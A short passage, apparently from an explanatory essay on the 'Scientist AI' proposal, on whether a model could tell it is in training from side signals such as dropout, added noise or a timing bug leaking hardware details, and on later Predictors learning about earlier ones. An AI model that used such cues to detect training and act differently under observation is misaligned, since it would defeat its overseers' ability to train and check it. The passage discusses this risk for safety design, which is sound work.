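Training may also give the solver clues about itself. Developers sometimes switch off random parts of a network during training, a technique called dropout, and sometimes add random noise when the network is in use. Researchers at LawZero have discussed whether a model could use such differences to detect that it is in training, regardless of the text it processes. Byrnes also warned that a timing bug in the code could leak information about the machine into the world model. So developers who want a solver to lack knowledge of itself have to control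 its hardware and training as well as the text it processes.

Scientist AI doesn't require keeping all information about Predictors out of their data. If people observe the effects of a Predictor's answers, they can add those observations to the data for a later Predictor, which will learn about the earlier one as it learns about anything else. The later Predictor might infer that the description also fits itself, but Bengio and colleagues argue that this would be dangerous only if it also had preferences about what happened next.
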